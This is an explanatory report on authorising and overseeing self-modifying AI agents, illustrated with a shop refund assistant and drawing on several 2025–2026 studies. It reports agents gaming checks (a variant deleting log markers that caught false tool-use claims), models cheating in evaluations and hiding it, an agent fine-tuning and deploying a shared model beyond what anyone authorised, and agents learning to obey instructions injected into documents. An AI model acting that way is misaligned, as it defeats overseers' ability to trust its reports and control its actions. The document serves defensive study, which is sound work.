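Companies often give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. The shop might let its assistant pay refunds of up to $20 at first, up to $50 after a hundred refunds without a complaint, up to $200 after five hundred, and any amount after two thousand. This looks cautious because the assistant starts with a low limit.

However, the assistant produces the evidence for its own promotion. With authority to pay $20 refunds, it can pay a hundred of them without a complaint and reach the $50 stage, then earn the $200 stage and the last one in the same way. Zhang and Zhang use the term "escalation closure" for the authority an agent already has plus everything it could earn by using that authority, including any further authority it earns along the way. Here the closure includes refunds of any size, so the shop accepts the risk of unlimited refunds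 on the first day. An assistant under an attacker's influence could be promoted as fast as an honest one, and perhaps faster, because few customers complain about a refund they didn't ask for.

A good record shows that the assistant handles ordinary refunds well, but not that it is secure against malicious emails.

The remedy is to make every route to dangerous authority depend on something the agent cannot produce, such as an outside audit, a person's signature or a test it cannot run on itself. The shop could set a ceiling of $200 but hold the agent's refund limit at $50 until the accountant signs, so that the agent cannot raise the limit by itself.

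The shop can safely use the assistant's own record to adjust its authority below the ceiling. If the record is misleading, the worst result is that the assistant reaches the ceiling, a level the manager has already accepted. Starting low still limits the damage from honest mistakes, but active authority tends to rise and stay high because evidence accumulates. Zhang and Zhang suggest letting unused authority lapse. This reduces the everyday risk but not the worst case, because the assistant can earn the authority back.

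Under this model, an assistant can earn trust through good work, as an employee does. The manager can look at its record and issue a new grant with a higher ceiling, but the ceiling cannot rise automatically. Her decision adds little protection if she sees only the assistant's own summary of its work.

### When old evidence no longer applies

A test result can be genuine and recent but describe an agent that has since changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore distinguishes whether each piece of evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current system. An evaluation of version 17 of a harness stays valid after the agent changes to version 18, but whether it still applies depends on what it covered. If the testers tried the assistant with many different notes about carriers, adding another such note changes little,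 but their results may not apply to a new model.

Shajari's method recalculates the agent's authority from the evidence that still applies and keeps it below a ceiling set by the responsible person. After a relevant change, the shop could restrict the assistant to drafting until it passes new tests, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep every permission if the earlier tests covered this kind of change. In Zhang and Zhang's approach, by contrast, a change outside the envelope suspends the whole grant.

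The method also responds to changes in the outside world. In Shajari's main example, a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets loses some of its authority when prices swing more widely than they did in the tests, even though the agent hasn't changed. A postal strike might have a similar effect at the shop if the assistant's tests assumed that most parcels arrive on time.

Some approvals become outdated while an action is waiting to run. To catch these, Shajari attaches a version number to the agent's authority. For example, suppose the system authorises an order under version 41 and queues it. If new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit before the order goes out, the version number rises to 42. The last checkpoint then rejects the order because the numbers differ, and the order needs a new authorisation. This works only if the system detects the change and the checkpoint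 sits where the action takes effect. Shajari tested the method only in trading, with a simulated broker.

### Copies, replacements and restored versions

A self-modifying agent may also produce several versions of itself that run at the same time. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units. It produces two modified copies, and each passes its review and receives the original's limit, so together they can spend 200. If each copy does the same, the resulting four can spend 400. Checking the copies one at a time does not reveal the increase, because no copy exceeds 100.

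The shop's payment tool prevents this if it keeps one running total for all copies, but not if it keeps a separate total for each registered assistant. That mistake is easy to make when every copy has its own credentials.

Zhu and Wang solve the problem with a shared ledger that the agents cannot edit. It records each version's parent, its share of the budget and what it has spent. Let $G$ be the original grant, $c$ the total that the first version and all its descendants have spent so far, and $b_i$ the budget that active version $i$ has left. The ledger accepts a new version only if

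$$c + \sum_i b_i \leq G$$

For example, if the original has spent 25 of its 100 units, the shop can give 40 of the remaining 75 to one copy and 35 to the other. The total, including the 25 already spent, is still 100. The original stops at the moment the copies start, so it cannot also spend the 75 units.

A replacement works the same way with a single successor. The ledger stops the old version and starts the new one in one indivisible step. If these were two steps and the computer crashed between them, both versions might be able to pay refunds. While a replacement is pending, the ledger also blocks new spending by the old version, which could otherwise use up money already reserved for its successor. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, the old version had spent 90 units, and the ledger let the new one spend only the remaining 10.

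Restoring an earlier version is a normal way to repair software, but it must not reset the budget. Suppose the assistant has spent 90 of its 100 units when the shop discovers a bad skill and goes back to last month's copy. If that copy returns with its original limit, total spending can reach 190. A second restoration could raise it to 290, and an agent that could trigger restorations could spend without limit. The ledger therefore treats the restored copy as a new version with a new identity, even if its code is identical to the old one. The copy needs a new approval and receives at most the 10 units that are left.

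The family record also helps when somebody withdraws an approval. Each version's entry lists all its ancestors, so if the shop revokes one of them, the ledger blocks the next protected action by any descendant, including a copy that was offline at the time. A descendant can continue only with a new grant from outside the family.

Zhu and Wang tested the ledger on 32 cases, 14 it should allow and 18 it should refuse, and compared it with four simpler rules.

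| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the grant for the whole session | 14 | Allows all 18 violations |
| End the grant after any change | 18 | Refuses all 14 legitimate changes |
| Revoke permissions along the chain of delegation | 23 | Misses nine violations, including some weakened controls and restored versions |
| Check each version against a fixed ceiling | 29 | Misses copied budgets and two cases of inherited authority |
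| Use the shared ledger | 32 | None |

These scores do not estimate how well the rules would work in practice. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, and the four simpler rules are their own minimal versions, not real products. Only eight of the cases concern replacements, copies and similar events, and a different mix would have produced different scores. The three violations that got past the fixed ceiling still matter, because one counterexample is enough to show that checking each version separately cannot protect a shared budget.

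Zhu and Wang also interrupted a replacement at 16 points while the program was saving it to disk. The system recovered the complete old state 12 times and the complete new state 4 times, and never ended up with two active versions or with none. They also connected the ledger to OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two public systems whose agents can produce changed versions of themselves, but tested only one descendant from each. The change to the Darwin Gödel Machine was a single edit they had scripted, and they did not run the system's own search for improvements.

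The prototype leaves out several things a real shop would need. It does not verify who sends a request, and it cannot merge two copies into one. It also never lets two active copies hold the same permission, so to run two refund assistants side by side, the shop would have to divide the permission between them, for example by region. The ledger's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it, a limit similar to that of Zhang and Zhang's theorem.

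### Credentials bound to a configuration

The October assistant could pay refunds under the March approval because its credentials stayed valid after it changed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working when the agent's tools change. A certificate names the model and contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from every tool's name, version, contents and permissions. Before granting access, a verifier recalculates the fingerprint from the current tools. If the two fingerprints differ, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new tool configuration.

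With this arrangement, the assistant's March credentials would have stopped working in June, on the day the engineer connected the payment tool. The check is also fast, since all the checks in Zhou's prototype together added about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call that normally takes 50 to 500. The time people spend on renewed approvals is the greater burden.

A fingerprint is in effect a very simple transition envelope, since the credential survives a change to anything the fingerprint leaves out. Zhou leaves out memory because it changes with every conversation. The credential would therefore stay valid after the note about dented boxes, and also after a move from drafting to paying. For tools whose code is secret, the fingerprint covers only their public description, so a supplier could change how such a tool works without changing the fingerprint.

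A certificate can name one model while another is running. To check, Zhou suggests resending earlier inputs and comparing the new answers with the old ones. In tests of nine models, repeated answers from the most consistent model matched in 98.7% of their characters, and those from the least consistent in 16.9%. Answers from different providers' models matched in 11.4% on average, so the method can recognise some models easily and others barely at all. Zhou also tested the system against several kinds of attack, mostly with automated tests of the algorithm, and notes that these do not measure resistance to real attackers.

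A fingerprint can cover more than tools. Kaptein and colleagues would fingerprint the agent's whole registered definition, including its prompts, and compare the fingerprint at the start of every task. Any difference would require a new registration. This would catch an edit to the assistant's instructions, though only when the next task begins. If the definition also included the notes, the assistant would have to stop and be registered again after almost every useful lesson. The rule in Zhu and Wang's test that refused all 14 legitimate changes had a similar effect.

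*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a skill cannot change for the rest of the session once an agent has loaded it. If the agent tries to edit the skill, a person must decide whether to allow the edit, and an approved edit creates a new skill that must pass verification before the next session. The assistant could still learn from today's customers, but it would not use the revised skill until tomorrow.

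### Rules on sequences of permitted actions

All these methods decide whether an agent may still use its permissions, but they do not prevent it from combining them badly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies limits on accumulated actions and enforcement at the moment of action as the two main gaps in current systems.

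Kaptein and colleagues give a simple example. An agent may read a customer database, and it may send emails outside the company. If it does the first and then the second, it may be leaking customers' data, but a check on either step alone would find nothing wrong. They therefore want each rule to consider what the agent has already done. In slightly changed notation, rule $j$ calculates

$$\pi_j(A, h, s, \Sigma)$$

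where $A$ is the agent, $h$ the history of the current task, $s$ the proposed next step and $\Sigma$ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the step would break the rule. An ordinary list of permissions is a special case that ignores everything except the agent and the type of action.

One of their rules scores outgoing messages by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. If the shop rates customers' addresses at 6 on a scale of 10, and the assistant has read one, any email it then tries to send outside the company scores 0.6. The shop decides which scores let an action through, which pause it for a person and which block it. For most rules, the system can store a few facts, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole history each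 time.

Other rules can't be checked without the shared record. A bank may have to keep the agents that advise companies on mergers apart from the agents that trade shares. If an advisory agent reads about a planned merger and then gives a task to a trading agent, each may have acted within its own permissions. Only a record that covers both agents can show that information may have passed between them.

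To combine the rules, the system calculates the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Two rules with scores of 0.5 and 0.2 give a combined score of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. Ten rules that each score only 0.1 give about 0.65, so many mild concerns can together block an action that no single rule would block. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules without enforcement at first, to see what they would have blocked. They present no experiments. In the working system they describe, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, because there is not yet enough data to treat them as probabilities.

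Their rule on human approval blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless an approval appears somewhere earlier in the task. As written, the approval need not be for the action now proposed, so an employee who approves one email could allow all the later ones. Anthropic's classifier sometimes made a similar mistake. The rule should require an approval that specifies the recipient and the content.

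Self-modification adds two more ways around such rules. An agent can write a script that reads the database and sends the email, and if the system counts running the script as one step, it won't detect the sequence inside. An agent can also use memory to split the steps between tasks. The sensitivity record covers only active tasks, so the assistant could read a customer's address on Monday, save it in a note and email it to someone on Thursday as part of another task. The rule would catch this only if the note kept the sensitivity rating of the data it came from.

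## Why running behaviour departs from what was specified

Limits on authority stop the refund assistant from doing things nobody permitted, but they don't make it do what the shop wanted. The shop relies on a specification for that, which is a statement of what a system must and must not do.

The specification for late parcels could be the shop's one-sentence rule that it refunds postage after a delay of more than five days. A test checks a single case against that rule. For example, a test might use a parcel promised for 3 May that arrives on 10 May, and pass if the assistant requests a postage refund. Runtime behaviour is what the assistant does with the messages customers really send. The specification, the test and the runtime behaviour can be inconsistent with one another even in software that nobody changes.

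### What a passed test establishes

The sentence about late parcels does not specify whether Sundays count, or whether a parcel has arrived when the driver leaves it with a neighbour. The program will still do something in both cases, and whoever writes tests from the same sentence will probably not think to check them. The assistant can then pass every test and still treat customers in a way the shop would not have chosen.

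Tests also cover only a sample of cases. Say the assistant handles 500 test orders without a mistake. If its true rate of mistakes is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is

$$(1-p)^{500}$$

This chance is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.6%, so by the usual statistical standard a clean run cannot rule out a rate that high. After $n$ clean tests, the limit is roughly $3/n$. A shop with 200 parcel queries a day could therefore pass all 500 tests and still make about one mistake a day. A language model adds uncertainty too, because it may answer the same message differently the next time.

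The calculation holds only if live cases resemble the test cases and the system in use is the same one that passed the tests. Ordinary software normally meets at least the second condition, but a self-modifying assistant may change within minutes of the last test.

One response is to review the specification instead of the code. *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* considers a coding agent that can regenerate itself from a written specification. If the specification is enough to produce the agent, the code becomes disposable and reviewers can audit the specification alone. A few pages of rules take less time to read than thousands of lines of code, but no specification contains what the refund assistant has learned from its customers. The shop would have to regenerate the assistant regularly and throw away its notes and skills, or keep them and accept that the specification no longer determines what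 the assistant does.

The same essay draws another difficulty from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into a form the computer can run, and programmers use existing compilers to build new ones. Thompson pointed out that a compiler can carry hidden malicious code and insert it into every later compiler it builds, even when the new compiler's written code is clean. Similarly, when an agent rewrites itself, a fault in the model or in the agent's first version can pass to later versions without ever appearing in the specification.

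Experiments have shown several ways that self-modification widens the gap between specification and behaviour. An instruction may not specify the means, a score may be used in place of the goal, a learned rule may lose one of its conditions, and accumulated experience may make an agent less likely to refuse requests. Someone reviewing the individual change could have noticed much more in some of these cases than in others.

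### When the instruction leaves the means open

Many companies now run open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers, and they may use one model for several jobs. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by the AI security research company Irregular, examined a case in which the same model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain.

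The application translated plain English requests into kelp, a query language the researchers invented. For example, a request to subtract a number from every rating in a table became one line of kelp. The model could not have learned kelp in its original training, and at the start the application got 0% of the test queries right.

The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned that model (trained it further on a set of examples) and replaced the old version with the new one. The new model then powered the application and all future copies of the coding agent.

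The agent acted within its instruction, which named an outcome, and fine-tuning is a standard way to improve a model. Whoever wrote the instruction may have had a smaller repair in mind, such as adding a description of kelp to the application's prompt, but the instruction did not rule out fine-tuning. Irregular argues that training a model and deploying it may each be legitimate, but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised.

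Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models were also more likely to propose it, and did so even when neither the task nor the code hinted at it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The researchers had given the agent everything it needed for retraining, so the experiment shows that this can happen during routine maintenance but not how often it does.

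Two side effects of fine-tuning make the result more serious. The updated model could absorb sensitive information from its training examples and later reproduce it without access to the source, and it lost a refusal it had learned earlier. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model. If the shop ran its refund assistant and coding agent on one model, a repair to its stock reports could make the refund assistant agree to things it used to refuse.

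A careful reviewer could have caught the leak of sensitive information by reading the training examples before training. The lost refusal would have been much harder to find, because it might not be visible in any of the examples and a test on kelp queries would not check for it. The reviewer would have needed a list of everything else that used the model, and tests of what each of those services should refuse. Irregular therefore wants controls on whether an agent may change the model at all and on how the new model is evaluated before it goes into service.

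Removing the training software would be a simpler precaution, but an incomplete one. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open 27-billion-parameter model that edits its own weights without any training run. The shop therefore has to protect the weights file itself and the step that loads it into the live system.

### When a score stands in for the goal

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an early example and one of the two public systems that Zhu and Wang later connected to their ledger. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and used test scores instead.

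The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it selects a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, producing a new agent. The new agent attempts ten tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is mediocre, because a weak agent may lead to a better one later.

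After 80 rounds, the best score on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came from changes to the harness, such as better editing tools. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent with a higher programming score is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because an agent that changes its own code is doing a programming task, but the score measures only what the benchmark's tasks test.

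The weakness appeared when the researchers gave the system a different target. Coding agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they had not. A checking function detected these false reports using special markers in the agent's logs. One variant scored well by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The function could no longer detect false reports, so the score improved whether or not the agent had become more honest.

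A reviewer could have seen this change, because the lines that wrote the markers were missing from the new version and the researchers kept a traceable record of the modifications. But a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might have mistaken the deletion for tidying, and one who saw only the score would have promoted the variant.

Searching through more candidates makes such accidents more likely. If each new version had a 1% chance of containing some trick that fools the check, the chance of at least one among 80 versions would be

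$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55$$

The 1% figure is invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it. The selection step then favours the trick, because a version that fools the check scores better than one that makes a small real improvement. A person who reviews only the winner sees none of the 79 alternatives.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems that develop the idea further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each version before using it as a parent, but a tool that an agent changes during a task may get its first real test on that task.

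The episode with the markers involved models from 2025, which were much weaker than today's, but newer models still look for forbidden shortcuts. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model the UK AI Security Institute had tested tried to cheat in at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations. The institute counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or expressly prohibited. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit it.

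These were tests of hacking ability, and the institute did not study agents that rewrite themselves, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a refund assistant. But an agent that saves its successful methods as skills could save a forbidden shortcut and keep using it. The models were also poor at admitting what they had done, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own description of a skill it has written.

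A score can mislead an agent even when nobody has asked it to optimise anything. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds of conversation, giving it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund after round 50, received a high rating for it, and adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings.

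The exact shape of the collapse is uncertain because there were only ten test requests at each point. The cause is clearer, but it would have been difficult to catch by reviewing single transactions. An accountant who examined that one refund might have called it a small mistake. The lesson the agent drew from the rating cost more than the refund itself, and the payment record did not contain that lesson.

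Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of these cases, leading models of the time harmed the user or the business by repeating actions that had succeeded before. In one, a medical assistant told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. The same models did nothing unsafe when they had no memories. Telling models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. These rates show how strongly a memory of a tempting shortcut can influence a model, but the researchers put the shortcuts in the histories deliberately, so the rates don't measure how often such memories would form in ordinary use.

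### When a learned rule loses its condition

An employee at a shop asks an AI assistant to read a supplier's email and carry out the request in it. The supplier wants a file of last month's orders, so the assistant creates one, and the employee thanks it. A week later, she asks it only to summarize an email from a stranger. This email also contains a request, and the assistant carries it out because it has learned that people are pleased when it follows requests in emails.

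In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions into a text that an agent will read. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, investigated whether ordinary, friendly feedback makes agents more vulnerable to this attack. The attacker in their experiments only placed a text where the agent would later read it, and never influenced what the agent learned.

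The experiments had two phases. During adaptation, a simulated user asked an OpenClaw agent to read a document or message, report on it and also complete the task described in it. If the agent did everything, the user thanked and praised it. If something was missing, the user said so and asked it to try again. In the test phase, the agent received new documents containing similar tasks, but the user asked only for the report or summary. A program then inspected the files and accounts, which are better evidence than the agent's own claims, to see whether the agent had done the extra task anyway.

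The agents did everyday tasks such as creating a file, sending a colleague a message or adding someone to a discussion channel. They learned in one of two ways. In skill evolution, the model stayed fixed, and a second model read the finished conversations and wrote skills for later use. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusted the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Each agent faced the same test documents, tools and settings before and after learning, so only the learned skills or weights could explain a difference.

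| Model | How it learned | Unauthorised tasks carried out before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Skills | 4.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Skills | 11.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Skills | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Inkling-Small | Skills | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Weights | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Weights | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Inkling-Small | Weights | 3.0% | 6.0% |

These figures are averages over five tasks. The rise from 4.7% to 53.5% took only twelve conversations per task. Results differed widely across models and tasks. The rate rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task under skill evolution and in 8 of 15 under reinforcement learning, and it stayed the same or fell in the rest.

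Wang and colleagues call this mistake authorisation conflation. The user praised the agent for doing a task she had asked for, but nothing in her feedback showed that the task was acceptable because she had asked. Both "carry out tasks found in documents" and "carry them out if the user asks" fit every conversation the agent had seen, so it could learn the first rule instead of the second.

To measure the mistake, they compared how often an agent carried out a task when asked, $e$, with how often it did so on the same documents when not asked, $u$:

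$$\text{authorisation gap} = e - u$$

An agent that acts when asked and otherwise holds back has a gap near 100 percentage points between how often it acts when asked ($e$) and how often it acts when not asked ($u$). On the task of creating a file in an online drive, GPT-OSS-120B started with $e = 64.7\%$ and $u = 8.8\%$, a gap of about 56 points. After reinforcement learning, both rates were 100%, so the gap was zero. Testing only requested tasks would have shown the improvement from 64.7% to 100% but missed the rise in unrequested actions.

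The same thing happened with other tasks. After skill evolution, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the requested summary of an email in 97.5% of conversations, up from 44.2%. In 62.5% of them it also added a colleague to a channel, which it had no authority to do.

### What kind of praise does the damage

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation with one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on one task, creating a file. They varied the conversations the agent learned from and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

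| Conversations the agent learned from | Unauthorised tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Twelve requested tasks, with praise for doing them | 35.8% |
| The same twelve, with criticism for doing them | 0.0% |
| Twelve requests to read a text without any task in it, with praise | 0.0% |
| Twelve praised tasks and twelve praised readings of texts without a task | 35.0% |
| Twelve praised tasks and twelve readings of texts with a task, with praise for leaving it alone | 5.8% |

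The unauthorised actions appeared when the agent received praise after completing a task from a document. Praise in general did no harm, and neither did reading documents. Mixing in ordinary reading requests made almost no difference. The agent improved when it received praise for seeing a task in a document and leaving it alone because nobody had asked for it. The 5.8% is best compared with the 35.0% in the row above it, because those two agents learned from the same number of conversations.

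The size of this improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because the skills can vary greatly between attempts. In the main experiment, the separate model that writes the skills worked from twelve praised conversations with the same agent on the same task, and happened to write a skill about checking where an instruction came from. With that skill, the agent carried out none of the unauthorised tasks. In another experiment with this model and task, the agent carried out 97.5% of the unauthorised tasks. The pattern across all six rows is still good evidence for the explanation, since the rate was 0% in every condition without praise for completed tasks.

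The learned behaviour also went beyond the tasks in the lessons. Researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B seven learned skills that favoured carrying out tasks, then tested it on 27 harmful instructions, some for actions it had never practised, such as deleting files. It obeyed in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills. The researchers had picked these instructions after a first round of screening, so the proportion is higher than it would be for harmful instructions in general.

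A common defence is to put markers around everything that comes from a tool or a document and tell the model that tasks inside the markers need the user's authorisation. With the markers, the failure rate fell from 97.5% to 47.5% for the agent with learned skills, and from 95.0% to 37.5% for the agent with changed weights. Both rates were 0% before learning. When the agents failed despite the markers, they reported that they had created the file as requested, although the user had requested only its contents.

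How much a reviewer could have seen depends on how the agent learned. Some skills were fairly plain, such as one that told the agent to turn the instructions in a file into a checklist and treat any item left undone as an error. A reviewer could object to that if she noticed that the skill never mentioned the user's wishes, but a missing condition is harder to notice than a bad instruction. Of the 17 skills that GPT-OSS-120B used for the online drive, seven told it to carry out such tasks, eight showed this in examples, and none required authorisation.

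Other skills looked harmless. All six that Qwen3.8-27B learned for the online drive were about how to format a reply. Their examples happened to show the agent creating the file that a document had named, and this was enough to bring the rate of unauthorised actions to 45%. Most reviewers would have approved the formatting advice without studying the examples. Reinforcement learning changed only the model's weights, so it left no text to review. Behaviour could also change quickly. On the online drive, GPT-OSS-120B's rate of unauthorised actions rose from 27.5% to 75.0% between the 24th and 32nd updates, so a check after the 24th would have missed most of the rise.

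### Approval used as feedback

These results matter for approval because an approval can both give permission and train the system. When the shop's manager approves a refund, she permits that refund. If the assistant also learns from her decisions, it may learn something broader than what she permitted. A grant can record what she approved and for how long, but a thumbs-up in a training set includes neither unless somebody adds them.

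People's tendency to approve most requests makes this worse. By Anthropic's count, they approve more than nine in ten of Claude Code's permission prompts. An agent that learned from such a record would see very few examples of where permission ends, much like the conditions in the second row of the table above. Approving too readily would then cause delayed as well as immediate harm, because each careless approval would also encourage similar requests or, if the agent can act without asking, similar actions.

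The shop can give the monitor the approvals it needs as a record of what is permitted without having the assistant learn from them. If the shop does want the assistant to learn from feedback, the control experiments suggest including cases where it was right to hold back, with feedback that says so. For example, an employee who asks for a summary and gets only a summary would have to praise the assistant for ignoring the request in the email. People rarely do this unprompted, because they don't notice an action that didn't happen.

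These results may not fully carry over to real use. The users were simulated, the praise came in fixed sentences, and the adaptation lasted only a dozen conversations (or 64 rounds of weight updates), whereas real work can go on for months. Every task in the main adaptation phase was authorised, which made the lesson unusually one-sided. A real user would sometimes object to an unwanted action, and the row with criticism suggests that objections help, but users can object only to actions they notice.

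### When experience weakens refusals

An agent's behaviour can also worsen without any single lesson that explains it. Drift is gradual change in behaviour through retained experience or repeated updates, without any decision to change it. Shao and colleagues use the broader term misevolution for any self-improvement that goes in an unintended and harmful direction, whether suddenly or gradually. Their best-known result, from September 2025, is about a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B.

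The agent worked through a benchmark of software bugs three times, each time summarising the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these summaries. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced a working harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the summaries, it neither refused nor succeeded on about a quarter of the requests, so counting only the working programs understates how much less cautious it became.

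The model's weights had not changed, and the summaries came from ordinary software repairs. When the researchers told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently, its refusal rate rose to 66.9% and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%. This reminder is easy to add and clearly helps, but it restored less than a third of the lost refusals.

Similar declines followed when other parts of an agent changed. Some models trained themselves on programming tasks they had invented, and became less safe although the tasks contained nothing harmful. Measurements at every tenth training step showed that safety declined gradually, whereas the refund agent had changed suddenly. Additional safety training raised the share of safe answers for one of these models only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

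An optimiser improved an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, for programming tasks, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. A reviewer who read the new workflow would have found no fault in it. It generated three answers independently and combined them, which is good practice for ordinary programming. But the combining step preferred detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tends to be the most dangerous, so a working attack could be favoured over a harmless imitation. An instruction to consider safety when combining answers raised refusals to 13.1%.

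Reusing a tool for a new task can also cause problems. In another of their examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Approving the tool for customer data would have been reasonable, because the fault arose from the later use.

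These results come from models more than a year old, and the sharp fall from 99.4% occurred in one model with one kind of memory. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, a later paper, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), also reports that agents become less safe when they reuse experience from harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues' own experiments included newer models but measured obedience to hidden instructions, not refusals of harmful requests. Several studies therefore support the general effect, but its size in the strongest current models remains an open question.

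Reviewing each memory would not have helped much here, because a note on how to narrow down a bug is true, useful and harmless, and the reviewer would be right to approve it. The agent's behaviour changed once many such notes had reached the model together. To detect this, the shop has to test the agent as it currently runs, with a fixed set of requests that it should refuse.

The shop must also compare each version with the one the manager originally approved, not just with the previous week's. Suppose the shop accepts each week's version if its refusal rate for these requests is no more than two percentage points below the previous week's. An assistant whose rate falls two points a week passes every time, and after twenty weeks the rate has fallen forty points. If the shop applies the same limit to the comparison with the approved version, the assistant fails in the second week.

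## What can be proved before a change is accepted

Tests only sample an assistant's behaviour, whereas a proof can cover every case, including messages that no customer has written yet. Proof is difficult for a self-modifying system because the system may change any part of itself, including the part that does the proving.

### A machine that changes only with a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets the strictest standard. It describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after this design.

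The machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a mediocre one, that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a better program and a proof that it is better. The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. These axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, the rules of probability, and whatever the builders know about the environment. Another axiom defines utility, the quantity the machine should maximise, such as its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

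The searcher builds proofs with six fixed instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect step. It also writes a candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs the candidate once it has proved, in simplified form, that

$$u(\text{run the candidate at time } t) > u(\text{keep searching at time } t)$$

Here $u$ is the expected utility. Continuing to search might turn up a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that adopting the candidate now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite proved in this way is the best available, provided the axioms are consistent.

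Some of these proofs could be short. Doubling the speed of one of the searcher's own routines is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install, and the machine can prove this without calculating either utility exactly. A useful proof about the refund assistant would be much harder, because it would need axioms about how customers write, how carriers report deliveries, and how a model with billions of weights responds to a new note. Nobody knows how to write these axioms. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also finds such proofs hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy observations, and uses statistical evidence instead.

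Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any change to itself that it cannot prove useful with the time and memory it has. With weak axioms, it may therefore run its mediocre first program forever. Schmidhuber left open which theorems the builders should supply at the start to make the machine practical.

Any mistake in the definition of utility also carries over into the proof. If the shop defined success as high ratings, the machine might correctly prove that giving unprompted refunds is an improvement. It could even rewrite its axioms and utility function if it first proved that doing so was useful by its current standard. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related design that receives its axioms and utility function from outside as read-only data, which is closer to Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be tamper-proof.

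### Why no gate can sort every change correctly

The shop doesn't need the best possible change, only an acceptable one. It might want a gate, a program that reads each proposed skill, accepts it if it never overpays a customer, and rejects it otherwise. A standard argument shows that no gate can be right about every skill:

1. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how someone has written them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly for every program.
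2. "Never overpays a customer" is a property of this kind.
3. An assistant that writes skills in a general programming language can produce any program.
4. The gate is itself a procedure, and it has to give an answer for every skill.

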